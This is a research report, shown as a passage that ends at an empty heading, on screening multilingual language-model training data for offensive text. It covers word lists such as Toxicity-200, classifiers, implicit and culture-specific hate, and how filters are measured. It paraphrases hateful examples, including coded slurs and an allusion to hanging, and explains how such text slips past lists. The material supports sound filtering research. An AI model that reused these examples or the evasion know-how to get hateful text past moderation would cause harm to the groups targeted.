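# Word lists and annotated labels for finding implicit and culture-specific offensive text in multilingual training data

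## What it means to screen a multilingual training corpus for offensive text

Before training a language model, developers look for offensive text in the training corpus and remove it, mark it or give it less weight. This step is called toxicity filtering. The training corpus is the large body of text, mostly web pages, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the usual reason for filtering, which is that web text often contains harmful material and developers hope that a model trained on less of it will produce less of it. Filtering is harder for a multilingual corpus because it has to work in dozens or hundreds of languages, most of which nobody on the team can read.

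"Toxic" is the field's umbrella term for profane, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit text, but its definition varies from work to work. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found no common definition. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) explicitly defines a "toxic" document, for filtering, as one that an automated classifier flags, regardless of how a human reader would judge it.

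Outsiders can only partly tell how developers filter training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys the filtering methods described in 55 technical reports, mostly on English language models. BERT, an early model, was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books with no check for harmful content. Later teams added filters, and some published them. Newer reports tend to disclose neither the filtering scripts nor the results, and the survey lists no filtering method for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Most of what outsiders can study therefore comes from open corpora.

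### Where a filter acts

Filtering by web address takes the least computation, because a program can reject a page without opening it, but it misses abusive comments under an ordinary newspaper article. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that bans 4.6 million domains and then scores every other address by the words in it. The developers chose not to filter page content because they feared that a classifier would remove too much text from minorities and that a word list would remove legal and medical pages. *FLUX* (2026) still uses address filters. Its pipeline begins with a public list of banned domains and then checks each address against three word lists, the most lenient of which requires two matches to reject a page. The domain list removed 12,057 documents, or 0.26% of the tokens, and the strictest word list removed another 343 documents.

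Other filters check the text of a page and keep or remove the whole page. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes the best-known case, the C4 corpus, whose filter removed any page containing a word on a set list. Filtering can also be done sentence by sentence. The Dolma team ran two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, over every sentence from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and deleted each sentence that scored above a set threshold. This keeps the rest of the page, but the classifiers score each sentence without the ones around it, so they can miss offence that depends on the previous sentence.

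### Word lists and classifiers

A word list is a file of words and short phrases whose presence marks a text as offensive. Checking texts against the list takes very little computing power and no training examples, so the method works even for languages with almost no other resources. The translation project behind *No Language Left Behind* (2022) built lists for 200 languages for this reason, but acknowledged that they cannot catch toxicity that doesn't depend on particular words, or any term that the compilers left out. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) describes the same tradeoff for web pages, where a list removes pages full of racial slurs but misses harmful pages that avoid the listed words and wrongly flags harmless pages that discuss or explain something using those words.

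A classifier is a model that scores how likely each text is to be toxic, and developers flag texts that score above a chosen threshold. It learns from annotated labels, which are people's judgements of example texts. For *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English web corpus, the developers took comments labelled for six kinds of abuse from a public competition, merged the six labels into toxic and non-toxic, and trained a version of BERT on the result. Because a classifier processes the whole text, it can in principle detect an insult made of ordinary words, but only if its training examples included such insults. In a language with no labelled examples, it has to apply what it learned from other languages (zero-shot transfer). *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that filters that rely on this transfer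 can misjudge local idioms, dialect, and slurs that a community has reclaimed.

Developers often use both word lists and classifiers. The WanJuan-CC team blocked about 13 million domains and 36,289 words, left out words likely to cause too much text to be deleted, and added classifiers to catch what the list missed as a result. Dan and colleagues describe a general shift from early pipelines that relied on lists or simple rules to current ones that often combine language identification, quality filters and toxicity classifiers.

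### Explicit and implicit toxicity

Explicit toxicity uses slurs, obscenities or open threats, while implicit toxicity demeans or threatens without profanity or slurs. This distinction draws heavily on *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), which defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages people for a protected characteristic such as race or gender.

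Their method of collecting examples also tests word lists. They gathered tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, then removed every tweet that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained a word from either of two published lists of swear words and slurs. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the remainder. Of the roughly 19,000 tweets on which a majority of workers agreed, 4,909 (about a quarter) were labelled implicitly hateful and another 933 explicitly hateful. A filter using only those two lists would have missed all of them. The proportions may not hold for the ordinary web, since the tweets came from hate groups, but they show that a lot of hostile writing can contain none of the listed words.

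Implicit toxicity takes several forms. A stereotype ties a whole group to a bad trait, as in a tweet that asks in apparent exasperation when the Black residents of one American city will stop killing one another. A dehumanising comparison likens people to animals, insects or disease, as in a Persian example that calls a foreign president and his supporters beasts. A veiled threat announces harm or a loss of rights in calm words, as in the statement that all immigration by non-white people should end. In irony, the writer says one thing and means another. For example, one tweet suggests that Disney hires only foreigners by feigning horror that the company will have to hire Americans.

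A coded term replaces a recognisable word with one that only insiders understand. *Cracking the Code* (2025) cites a Chinese post that refers to homosexuality by the initials of its romanised spelling and calls it a social problem that somebody ought to deal with. Of these forms, the coded term is the one that a word list can catch, once someone has noticed it and added it. But new terms keep appearing, so a list needs constant upkeep. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) gives the examples of "snowflake" and "Karen", everyday English words that have become insults. Listing such words also flags their harmless uses, such as "snowflake" in a weather report.

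The forms overlap, as ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge about their six classes. Those classes also reflect their origin. The largest, at 24% of the final set, is "white grievance", the complaint that the majority is the real victim of racism. This category suits American hate groups but would be an odd one to start with for Persian or Hindi.

### Culture-specific offence

Culture-specific offence is text whose offensiveness depends on the history, norms or usage of a particular community. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) say in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* that English-centred systems miss both this and implicit hate. Culture-specific offence comes in three kinds, which cause different errors.

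Some words are offensive in one place and harmless in another. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the short form of "Pakistani" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) gives the example of an English word that is benign in British usage and a slur against gay men in American usage. Sorting a corpus by language does not separate the two meanings of such a word, because both belong to the same language, so any single rule for the word will be wrong in some places.

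Other offensive words are local and have no English entry to translate from, so a list translated from English will lack them. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, found that classifiers had the same gap. They tested Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. A sentence with a common Hindi obscenity scored 0.10, and the same sentence with its English equivalent scored 0.97. An Indian insult for journalists, a blend of "press" and "prostitute", scored 0.18, against 0.71 when the researchers spelled the idea out in plain English. The service also scored some harmless text too high. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. These scores describe the service as it was in 2021. Replacing one version of a model is easier than fixing the cause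 of these errors, a shortage of material from outside the richest English-speaking countries.

The hardest offensive text to find looks harmless to readers who don't know the history behind it. In *ParsHate*, a set of 10,000 Persian tweets labelled by native speakers, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) quote a tweet that asks Iran's clerics what colour of rope they would like. The question contains no hateful words, but an Iranian reader recognises a call for hanging. The researchers' classifier, trained on these same tweets, marked it as not hateful. Cultural or historical reference was the most common strategy in the implicitly hateful tweets, appearing in 48% of them, and the one on which annotators agreed least. Their agreement was 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.55 for sarcasm and figurative language. They disagreed mostly because some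 recognised an allusion that others missed. All three were native speakers of Persian, so speaking the language is evidently not enough to recognise these references.

Whether text is implicit is separate from whether it is culture-specific. The Hindi obscenity is culture-specific but explicit to anyone who speaks Hindi. The insinuation that a minority is prone to crime is implicit, but readers in almost any country would understand it. The question about the rope is both implicit and culture-specific, and a common English swear word is close to being neither. A local speaker can add the Hindi word to a list in a minute, but any entry that catches the rope tweet will also catch pages about sailing and climbing.

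### How to measure a filter

Whatever the method, the same few measures describe how well a filter works. Suppose that people have read 100 texts and found 20 of them toxic, 12 explicitly and 8 implicitly, and that a filter then produces the following (invented) result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly toxic | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Implicitly toxic | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Harmless | 4 | 76 | 80 |
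| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter flags: 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic: 12 of 16, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

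The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a filter that flagged nothing would still get 80 texts right, compared with 88 for this one.

AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The 20 toxic and 80 harmless texts form 1,600 pairs, and if the toxic text scores higher in 1,360 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC suits classifiers better than plain word lists, which return only yes or no.

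Overall recall can be much higher than recall for implicit texts. In the table, it is 60% overall, 92% for explicit texts and one in eight for implicit ones. The gap can be even larger in real results. Bokaei and colleagues trained two open models, LLaMA-3 and Gemma-3, on their Persian tweets and reached F1 scores of 79 and 78 out of 100, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. Both models scored about 84 on explicit hate, but only 4.4 and 6.2 on implicit hate. These low scores barely affect the overall figure because only 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit, yet implicit tweets made up about 31% of the hate that the LLaMA-3 classifier missed.

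Implicit hate made up a smaller share (22%) of the misses by GPT-5, a stronger general model that the same researchers used without any training on the Persian labels. However, GPT-5 also flagged neutral metaphors as hateful. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter et al., 2025) had found a related weakness in ten earlier language models across many languages. Their overall accuracy was acceptable, but they had low agreement with human judges and particular trouble with subtle harm such as microaggressions.

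Research on hate detection has been slow to address implicit hate. In a 2026 journal article, Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 and graded each against ten quality criteria. Vergani (2026), summarising the review in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, reports that by the reviewers' own grading only 17 of the studies (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, although more than half used transformers or large language models, which are better at interpreting words in context. The studies concern online hate detection, but corpus builders have little reason to expect better from their filters, since teams such as those behind Dolma and WanJuan-CC trained their classifiers on labelled comments from the same line of research. Six of the 56 studies, all from 2024 or 2025, connected a language model to a structured source of knowledge, an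 approach the reviewers propose for interpreting cultural references.

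## How to build a word list and run it over a corpus

The stock-photo company Shutterstock compiled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, one of the best-known word lists in corpus building, to keep certain words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. The compilers admit that the choice of words is subjective. They asked what they would not want to suggest that people look at, noted that the answer varies by culture, language and place, and made their best guess. The list covers 28 languages and variants, including Canadian French, Esperanto and Klingon. The company invited the public to add words, particularly in languages other than English.

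A bad entry does more harm when it decides which web pages a language model learns from than when it removes a search suggestion, since the user can still type the word in full. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the C4 corpus, used Shutterstock's list to remove every page containing a listed word. Other cleaning steps remove pages that contain placeholder text or a curly bracket. The researchers grouped offensive language with these because they thought none of it was likely to help with their intended tasks. The word filter removes a long court report that quotes one listed obscenity as well as a page of pornographic spam.

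*mT5* (2020) extended C4 to 101 languages. It replaced a rule about English end punctuation but kept the rule that removes pages with bad words. Shutterstock's word lists would cover at most about a quarter of those languages.

*Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch model, applies the one-word rule with a list made for Dutch. The list includes "zak", the ordinary word for a bag, and "uilskuiken", an owl chick, because both are also insults. The developer called the list strict but accepted the losses because the model had already gone through its main training on other text, so the additional Dutch dataset could be smaller and cleaner. A team training a model from scratch has less text to spare.

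*List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, an unofficial successor to Shutterstock's list, merges it with other lists from around the web. Its compiler says nobody maintains the original any more. The merged list has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, from 11 entries for Tetum, a language of Timor, to 12,996 for English. Many of the English entries are altered spellings that people use to get past filters. The compiler put 51 doubtful words in a separate file with the reason for each, such as a medical, religious or historical meaning. The compiler also asks native speakers to review the work, and recommends using the lists as one of several quality signals or as raw material for training a classifier.

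### Building Toxicity-200

*No Language Left Behind* gives an unusually full account of how to build word lists for many languages at once. The team built its 200 lists, known as Toxicity-200, to detect offensive words that a translation system had added to a text.

The team began with an English list of profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, frequent hate speech terms and expressions used for bullying. The list also included words for body parts associated with sex, vulgar or not. Professional translators then translated the list using a template that gave each entry's type (such as slur, sexual term or abbreviation), part of speech, register (slang, vulgar or formal) and a pointer to the dictionary definition of its offensive sense. This information matters because many insults are also ordinary words. A translator who sees only the English word "ass" might reasonably translate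 it as "donkey".

Translators could replace an ambiguous word with a phrase of up to three words. In English, for instance, the entry "screw" would flag ordinary text from hardware shops, while "screw you" would rarely do so. However, the phrase would miss hostile uses of the word in other constructions.

The template also had a section where translators could suggest up to about forty offensive terms that have no easy English equivalent, each with an explanation or a literal description. An inflected word counted as one term, however many forms it had. In another section, a second translator could review the work, comment on it and propose more entries.

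Translators who thought they had to translate everything tended to produce an equivalent even where none existed, so the team began asking them to say first whether their language had one. It also added an hour of training and began testing the lists on varied texts to find ambiguous words to replace with phrases. Each round of testing improved the lists less than the one before. The team warned translators about the content and let them decline the work, partly because writing such language down, even as a translation, is riskier in some countries than in others.

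The finished lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143 and a mean of 271. Much of this spread comes from grammar. The program that applies the list looks for exact strings, so each form of a word needs its own entry. An English noun usually has two forms, while a Czech noun has seven cases in both singular and plural, which makes up to fourteen forms, although some coincide. The Czech list has 2,534 entries and the Polish list has 2,004. Both would have been longer if the team had not told translators to leave out rare and archaic forms.

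Compound words have a similar effect. The Dutch list in *Fietje* has separate entries for at least four insults that end in "zak", and a whole-word search for "zak" would find none of them.

The length of a list therefore says little about its coverage. The successor to the Shutterstock list has only 343 Czech entries, far fewer than Toxicity-200, but 12,639 Polish entries, more than six times as many as Toxicity-200. A team also cannot compare languages by counting matches, because a list with more word forms or more ambiguous words will produce more matches in the same text. *No Language Left Behind* corrected for this by measuring the match rate in translations of the Bible, whose content should be much the same in every language, and subtracting it from the rates in its other texts.

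### Matching the list against a text

The matching program, later named ETOX, follows a simple procedure:

1. Convert the text and the list to lower case.
2. Find where each word begins and ends.
3. Search for each entry as a complete word or phrase.
4. Count how many different entries occur, ignoring repeats.
5. Flag the text if the count reaches one (the one-item rule) or two (the two-item rule).

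The second step is harder than it looks. *No Language Left Behind* describes a match as an entry with a space, or the start or end of the line, on each side. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, describe the same method but also accept punctuation as a boundary. This small difference can change the result. Suppose that a list contains "damn" and "crap", and that the text is:

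"Damn, the scrap dealer sold me crap, and his damn van blocked the road."

The program converts the sentence to lower case and ignores the "crap" inside "scrap" because an "s" comes directly before it. If only spaces and line ends count as boundaries, the first "damn" and the word "crap" also fail to match, because each has a comma after it. Only the second "damn" matches, so the count is one. If punctuation also counts as a boundary, "crap" and both uses of "damn" match, but the count is two because both uses of "damn" are the same entry. The one-item rule flags the sentence in both cases, and the two-item rule flags it only when punctuation counts as a boundary.

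The two-item rule wrongly flags less text but misses far more toxic text. The translation team preferred it for removing training examples and used the one-item rule to estimate how much toxic text a collection might contain.

Lowercasing lets the program find words at the start of a sentence, but it also removes the distinction between words that differ only in capitalization. In English, some men's first names are also vulgar nouns, so a page about a person with such a name can match the list many times.

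Some writing systems put no spaces between words. For five languages, including Chinese, Korean and Burmese, the translation team used SentencePiece, a program that learns from a large sample of text how to cut sentences into frequent pieces. The team cut up both the text and the list entries, then compared the pieces. The program may cut a word differently in a sentence than when the word stands alone, in which case the comparison fails.

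Costa-jussà and colleagues later left out 27 languages because neither ordinary word boundaries nor SentencePiece could separate words reliably. These included Burmese, Thai, Khmer and Lao, as well as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, which do use spaces between words. A likely reason for the last three is that many programs treat the vowel signs attached to letters in their scripts as punctuation, and so split words in the middle.

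Vietnamese has the opposite problem, because one word can consist of two or three syllables separated by spaces. The developers of ROOTS, a multilingual corpus discussed below, therefore checked each syllable alone and every run of two or three neighbouring syllables.

A program that ignores word boundaries can remove a lot of harmless text. *UniMax* (2023), which describes an updated version of the mC4 corpus, reports that a few Chinese and Japanese entries in the old lists each removed more than 10% of all the documents in a language because they matched parts of common, harmless words. Deleting those entries more than doubled the size of the Chinese part of the corpus.

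The 10% limit is useful to any team because nobody needs to read the language to apply it. A program can count how many documents each entry removes and send the entries that remove the most to a native speaker. The limit will not catch an entry that wrongly removes 1% of the documents in a language, and many such entries together could do as much harm as one that exceeds the limit.

### From matches to a decision about a page

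The team has to decide how many matches are enough to remove a page. A common alternative to counting matches is to measure their share of all the words on the page. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes such a filter for Indian languages, with a list of sexual and otherwise unsuitable words written for those languages. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, filtered data for a German and English model with the German and English files of the Shutterstock list, removing texts in which more than 0.5% of the words were profane. They chose this over C4's rule to keep documents with only an isolated swear word.

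The following table applies three rules to four invented pages:

| Page | Remove at one listed word | Remove at two different listed words | Remove above 0.5% listed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment of 100 words, with one swear word | Removed | Kept | Removed (1%) |
| Court report of 3,000 words, quoting three listed words twice each | Removed | Removed | Kept (0.2%) |
| Pornographic spam of 400 words, with ten listed words used 40 times in all | Removed | Removed | Removed (10%) |
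| Post of 300 words that politely demands the expulsion of a minority | Kept | Kept | Kept (0%) |

A share-based rule protects long documents much better than short ones. With a limit of 0.5%, a single listed word removes any text of fewer than 200 words, so the rule tolerates the isolated swear word that Gold and colleagues wanted to allow only in texts of at least that length. A page of 10,000 words can contain 50 listed words and stay in the corpus. This suits novels and court reports, but it also lets through a long comment thread with a few vicious posts.

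No choice of rule helps with the last page in the table, because there is nothing on it to count.

*UniMax* softened the rule in another way, by keeping a random 0.1% of the pages with bad words and removing the rest. This was meant to expose the model to every term at least occasionally, since it may later have to recognise toxic text. On average, a word that appears on a million otherwise acceptable pages would remain on about a thousand.

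Some entries are also stronger evidence of toxicity than others. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) distinguishes strings that are toxic in any context from those that are toxic only in some, and notes that Toxicity-200 contains both. The matcher treats them alike. A team could instead mark the context-dependent strings in the list and count them only when another listed word appears nearby. The template for Toxicity-200 already collected much of the information needed for this.

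### Why lists reach so many languages, and what translation leaves out

Word lists need no labelled examples, so they cover far more languages than classifiers do. ETOX covers 200 languages, while Detoxify, an open-source classifier, covers seven. García Gilabert and colleagues used both, but when they extended their experiments to another 158 languages, they had to rely on ETOX alone because they knew of no classifier that covered so many.

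Because lists also take little compute, Gold and colleagues applied their rules and lists early to leave less text for the later steps, which take more. The profanity filter was one of several steps, including other rules and lists and the removal of duplicates, that together cut their German web text from 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion before a trained model scored any of it for educational quality.

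A list is also easy to inspect and repair. Anyone can open the file, find the entry that removed a page and argue about whether it belongs there. Costa-jussà and colleagues count this as an advantage over classifiers because it makes biases harder to hide. In *UniMax*, the developers could repair the list by deleting the faulty Chinese and Japanese entries once they had found them. Correcting a classifier that had learned the same mistake would have meant finding new examples and retraining it.

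However, these advantages depend on having the right entries, and translation is an unreliable way to get them. The first drafts of almost all the Toxicity-200 lists were translations from English, mostly American English. Some American entries have no equivalent elsewhere, and a translator who supplies one anyway may add a harmless word to the list. Local terms with no English counterpart, such as the Indian insult for journalists mentioned earlier, are missing unless someone adds them. The team expected racial and ethnic slurs to be among the hardest terms to translate.

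The about forty local additions fill only part of this gap. The team found that allowing unlimited additions produced too many doubtful entries, while limiting them hindered the work. The team also had far fewer translators to choose from for less-resourced languages, so a list may reflect the outlook of one or two people. Some lists were unusable for certain purposes. Costa-jussà and colleagues excluded the lists for Igbo, a major Nigerian language, and Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines, because too many entries were toxic only in certain contexts.

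The translation team that built Toxicity-200 cautioned against assuming that its lists would work for moderating content or suppressing toxic output from models. It pointed out that the lists match educational pages about biology and health, for example. The team did not design Toxicity-200 as a ready-made filter for training corpora.

### Lists that local speakers write

An alternative is to start with people who know the country. Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, did this for HATELEXICON, a lexicon for Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. They employed three annotators in Brazil, four each in Germany and India, and two in Kenya. The annotators supplied slurs, names of groups that hate speech targets, and neutral words that often appear in hateful posts, with a short description of each. They could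 use any source, and the other annotators from the same country checked their suggestions. The lexicon has 45 terms for Brazil, 50 each for Germany and India, and 116 for Kenya.

Some of these terms would be very hard to find by translating an American list. In India, the English word "peaceful" can be a slur against Muslims. In Germany, hostile writers call refugees "Goldstücke", or gold pieces. One Kenyan entry is an anatomical word that mocks Luo men for being uncircumcised. Local annotators can find such terms, but that does not make the terms safe to put in a filter. Under C4's rule, the entry "peaceful" would remove a lot of harmless English text. For such words, the annotators would also have to supply the phrases in which the word is an insult, as the translators of Toxicity-200 did for ambiguous terms.

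HATELEXICON labels each term as a slur, a target or neutral, and allows more than one label. One German word has two labels because gay men use it for themselves and others use it against them. A corpus builder would need these labels because a filter that used the whole lexicon would remove much of what the targeted groups write about themselves. Thirty of the 45 Brazilian terms are neutral, including the Portuguese word for "hour", and the targets include words such as "Muslim" and the German for "refugee".

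The researchers intended the lexicon for a different use, choosing training examples for classifiers when only a few are available. They trained one classifier on 64 random examples and another on 64 chosen to include as many slurs and targets as possible. The second had a slightly higher F1 score, at 0.54 against 0.51 in German and 0.50 against 0.47 in Hindi. However, scores varied by about as much between samples, so this is only weak evidence that the lexicon helped.

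Local speakers also wrote the lists for ROOTS, but with much narrower instructions. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages, which an international group of volunteers assembled to train the BLOOM model. The group took 38% of the text from an existing web crawl and filtered that part by the share of flagged words on each page. It used the crawl only for the 13 languages in which native speakers could set the filters. These speakers picked a separate limit for each language, using a tool that showed how each setting affected real documents. *BLOOM* (2022) also reports that fluent speakers chose both the limits and the word lists for each language.

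The group gathered existing lists and asked native speakers to keep only words associated with pornography and always used in a sexual sense. It also asked them to remove any word with a medical, scientific or everyday use, all insults, and every word referring to race or sexual orientation. The filter then removed about 1% of the documents in each language.

These instructions avoid many of the errors described above, since a list without identity terms cannot remove a page merely for mentioning gay people. They also prevent the lists from detecting hate speech, even the most explicit kind. The lists were meant to find pornographic spam, which Laurençon and colleagues expected to contain a good deal of shocking and sexist material anyway. Racist text could therefore remain in ROOTS even though developers filtered the corpus with "flagged words".

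*MADLAD-400* (2023) uses an even narrower list to find Chinese pornography. Many of its entries are names and misspelled names of websites, or long strings of characters that advertise free videos. Such strings are unlikely to appear on an ordinary page. Short entries are still risky. For example, "ae86" is also the model code of a well-known Toyota.

### Word lists in corpora from 2025 and 2026

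Word lists are still in use, though recent developers tend to give them a smaller role. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls lists of toxic keywords a popular way to filter, but its example is C4, which is seven years old. The German and English corpus of Gold and colleagues is better evidence that developers still rely on the Shutterstock files in 2026, though they now limit the share of profane words instead of applying the one-word rule.

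Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Mangosteen*, used word lists in two ways to build a Thai corpus of 47 billion tokens. First, they adapted C4's rule by writing their own Thai list and running a Thai word segmenter over the text before matching, because Thai has no spaces between words. Second, they used lists to produce training data for adult-content and gambling classifiers. They included gambling because gambling sites are illegal in Thailand, yet general-purpose multilingual corpora contain a lot of text from them. A document became a positive example if it contained at least three different words from the relevant list. For gambling, they added documents that a language model had identified as promoting it. People then checked a random sample of the examples.

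This second use helps when labelled text is scarce, as it is in a language like Thai. The classifier can learn which other words tend to appear alongside the listed ones, and so flag pages that the list alone would miss. But if every positive example contains three listed words, the classifier is never trained on a positive example without any. The method therefore suits pornography and gambling, where pages repeat a predictable vocabulary, much better than it would suit implicit hate.

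Word lists also have uses besides filtering. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a system that rewrites toxic sentences politely. The system uses a lexicon in 15 languages to mark the offensive words that the rewriting model should change.

Other recent teams have moved to classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual model, trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the documents with the highest scores. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) also relies on a toxicity score for each document in its Portuguese corpus. The *Apertus* classifiers cover eight European languages and Chinese, all of which have plenty of text and existing labelled data. For most of the 200 languages in Toxicity-200, a team would first have to collect labels to train such a classifier.

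## How to test a word list for misses and wrong removals

A word list can miss toxic text or remove harmless text. Finding these errors requires comparing the list's results with human judgements of the same texts, because counting matches doesn't reveal them. Researchers have done this with comments, speech and web pages, though far more thoroughly in English than in any other language.

### Recall on translated comments

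*No Language Left Behind* tested its Toxicity-200 word lists on Jigsaw, a public collection of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for several kinds of toxicity, including obscenity, threats and insults. The paper used only short comments, of which 13.8% had at least one toxic label. It had no labelled comments for most of its 200 languages, so it translated the English ones with its own translation model, assumed that each translation kept the original comment's label, and ran each language's list over the translations.

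The results below are in percent. The means cover only the languages that the model translated reasonably well. The last row is for a program that labels half of the comments toxic at random.

| Language and rule | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, one item | 71.4 | 62.8 | 6.6 | 66.8 |
| English, two items | 19.7 | 88.1 | 0.4 | 32.3 |
| French, one item | 63.6 | 59.6 | 6.7 | 61.6 |
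| French, two items | 14.2 | 79.2 | 0.6 | 24.1 |
| Mean of translated languages, one item | 22.8 | 56.0 | 2.6 | 29.0 |
| Mean of translated languages, two items | 3.2 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Random guessing | 51.4 | 14.1 | 49.8 | 22.2 |

Out of 10,000 such comments, 1,380 would be toxic. In English, the one-item rule would catch about 985 of them and wrongly flag about 570 harmless comments. The two-item rule would catch only about 270 and wrongly flag about 35. Both rules would have lower precision in a corpus with a smaller share of toxic text.

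In the other languages, the average list's main weakness was missing toxic comments. Even under the one-item rule, it missed more than three-quarters of them. Its F1 of 29.0 is not far above the 22.2 for random guessing, but F1 slightly understates the list's usefulness here. Random guessing gets its score by flagging half of all comments, which no corpus builder would accept. When the list flagged a comment, it was right 56% of the time, four times as often as random guessing.

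Some of the missed toxicity may have disappeared in translation. If the model softened an insult or left it out, the comment still counted as toxic but the list had nothing to match. The team acknowledged that translation can change how toxic a text is. The French result suggests that little recall is lost when both the translation and the list are good, but the test cannot show which of the two lowered recall in other languages. The team also suspected that its program did not always separate words correctly in the scripts of Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi, which had some of the lowest scores.

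The test is also limited because every comment was originally in English. Even better translations would be unlikely to contain insults that exist only in Hindi or Telugu, so the test provides almost no evidence about the local terms that translators added to the lists or left out.

### Recall on human-labelled speech

Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) avoided translated text in *MuTox* by asking native speakers to label short clips of speech in 30 languages. A speech recognition program transcribed the clips, and ETOX, the matching program for Toxicity-200, searched the transcripts. The researchers compared ETOX with a classifier trained on part of the same labelled data. To make the comparison fair, they set the classifier's threshold in nearly every language so that its precision was at least 0.3, or equal to ETOX's precision where that was higher.

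The list had an average F1 of 0.19 and the classifier 0.38. On average, the list found 35% of the toxic test clips, and the classifier found 58% when it worked from the same kind of transcripts. The list's recall was above 0.8 for profanity but much lower for hate speech and for violent or bullying language. The labelling guidelines include a typical example that the list would miss because each word is harmless on its own, in which a speaker tells someone that it would be a shame if something happened to their family.

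The averages hide very large differences between languages:

| Language | List's precision | List's recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Polish | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Mandarin and Urdu lists caught none of the 140 toxic clips in Mandarin or the 278 in Urdu. A team that relied on them alone would in effect have no filter for those languages, and might not notice.

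The high recall in Polish and Finnish overstates how well the list works. Outside English and Spanish, the researchers used the list to help choose which clips to label. More than 2,000 of the 4,000 Polish clips were included because both the list and an existing classifier had flagged them. Toxic clips without a listed word were less likely to be sampled, so the list's measured recall is higher than it would be on ordinary speech. The precision figure implies that the Polish list flagged roughly 950 of the 1,484 test clips, or nearly two-thirds. A flagged clip was only slightly more likely to be toxic (12%) than a random test clip (9%).

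For English and Spanish, the researchers chose clips with a classifier instead of the list, so the recall of about a third in those languages is more believable. It is still much lower than the English list's 71% on Wikipedia comments. Speech recognition errors in swear words and aggressive tone that labellers could hear but transcripts don't record may explain some of the gap. They cannot explain most of it, because the classifier found 67% of the toxic English clips from transcripts at the same precision. A team therefore cannot assume that recall measured on one kind of text will hold for another.

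Costa-jussà and colleagues also checked the list entry by entry, which is more useful for repairing it. In the English clips, 110 different entries matched something, and 59 of them had a precision above 0.4. The worst were mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool", which matched often but which labellers seldom judged toxic. Variants of the two most common English swear words had a precision above 0.8 and accounted for a considerable share of the toxic clips found. Slurs rarely matched, but their matches were usually correct. In Spanish, 110 of the 187 entries that matched had a precision above 0.4, and the correct matches were spread over many more words than in English. A few entries can therefore cause most of the wrong matches, and a team can find them by counting the wrong matches for each entry.

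Classifiers have improved since then. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes OmniTOX, a successor trained on much of the same labelled data. OmniTOX raised the mean AUC over the 30 languages from 0.80 to 0.86. It accepts text in more than 1,600 languages, so word lists no longer have the widest nominal coverage. However, its developers had labels to test it in only 30 of those languages, and its AUC across them ranged from 0.66 to 0.97.

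### What native speakers found among the flags

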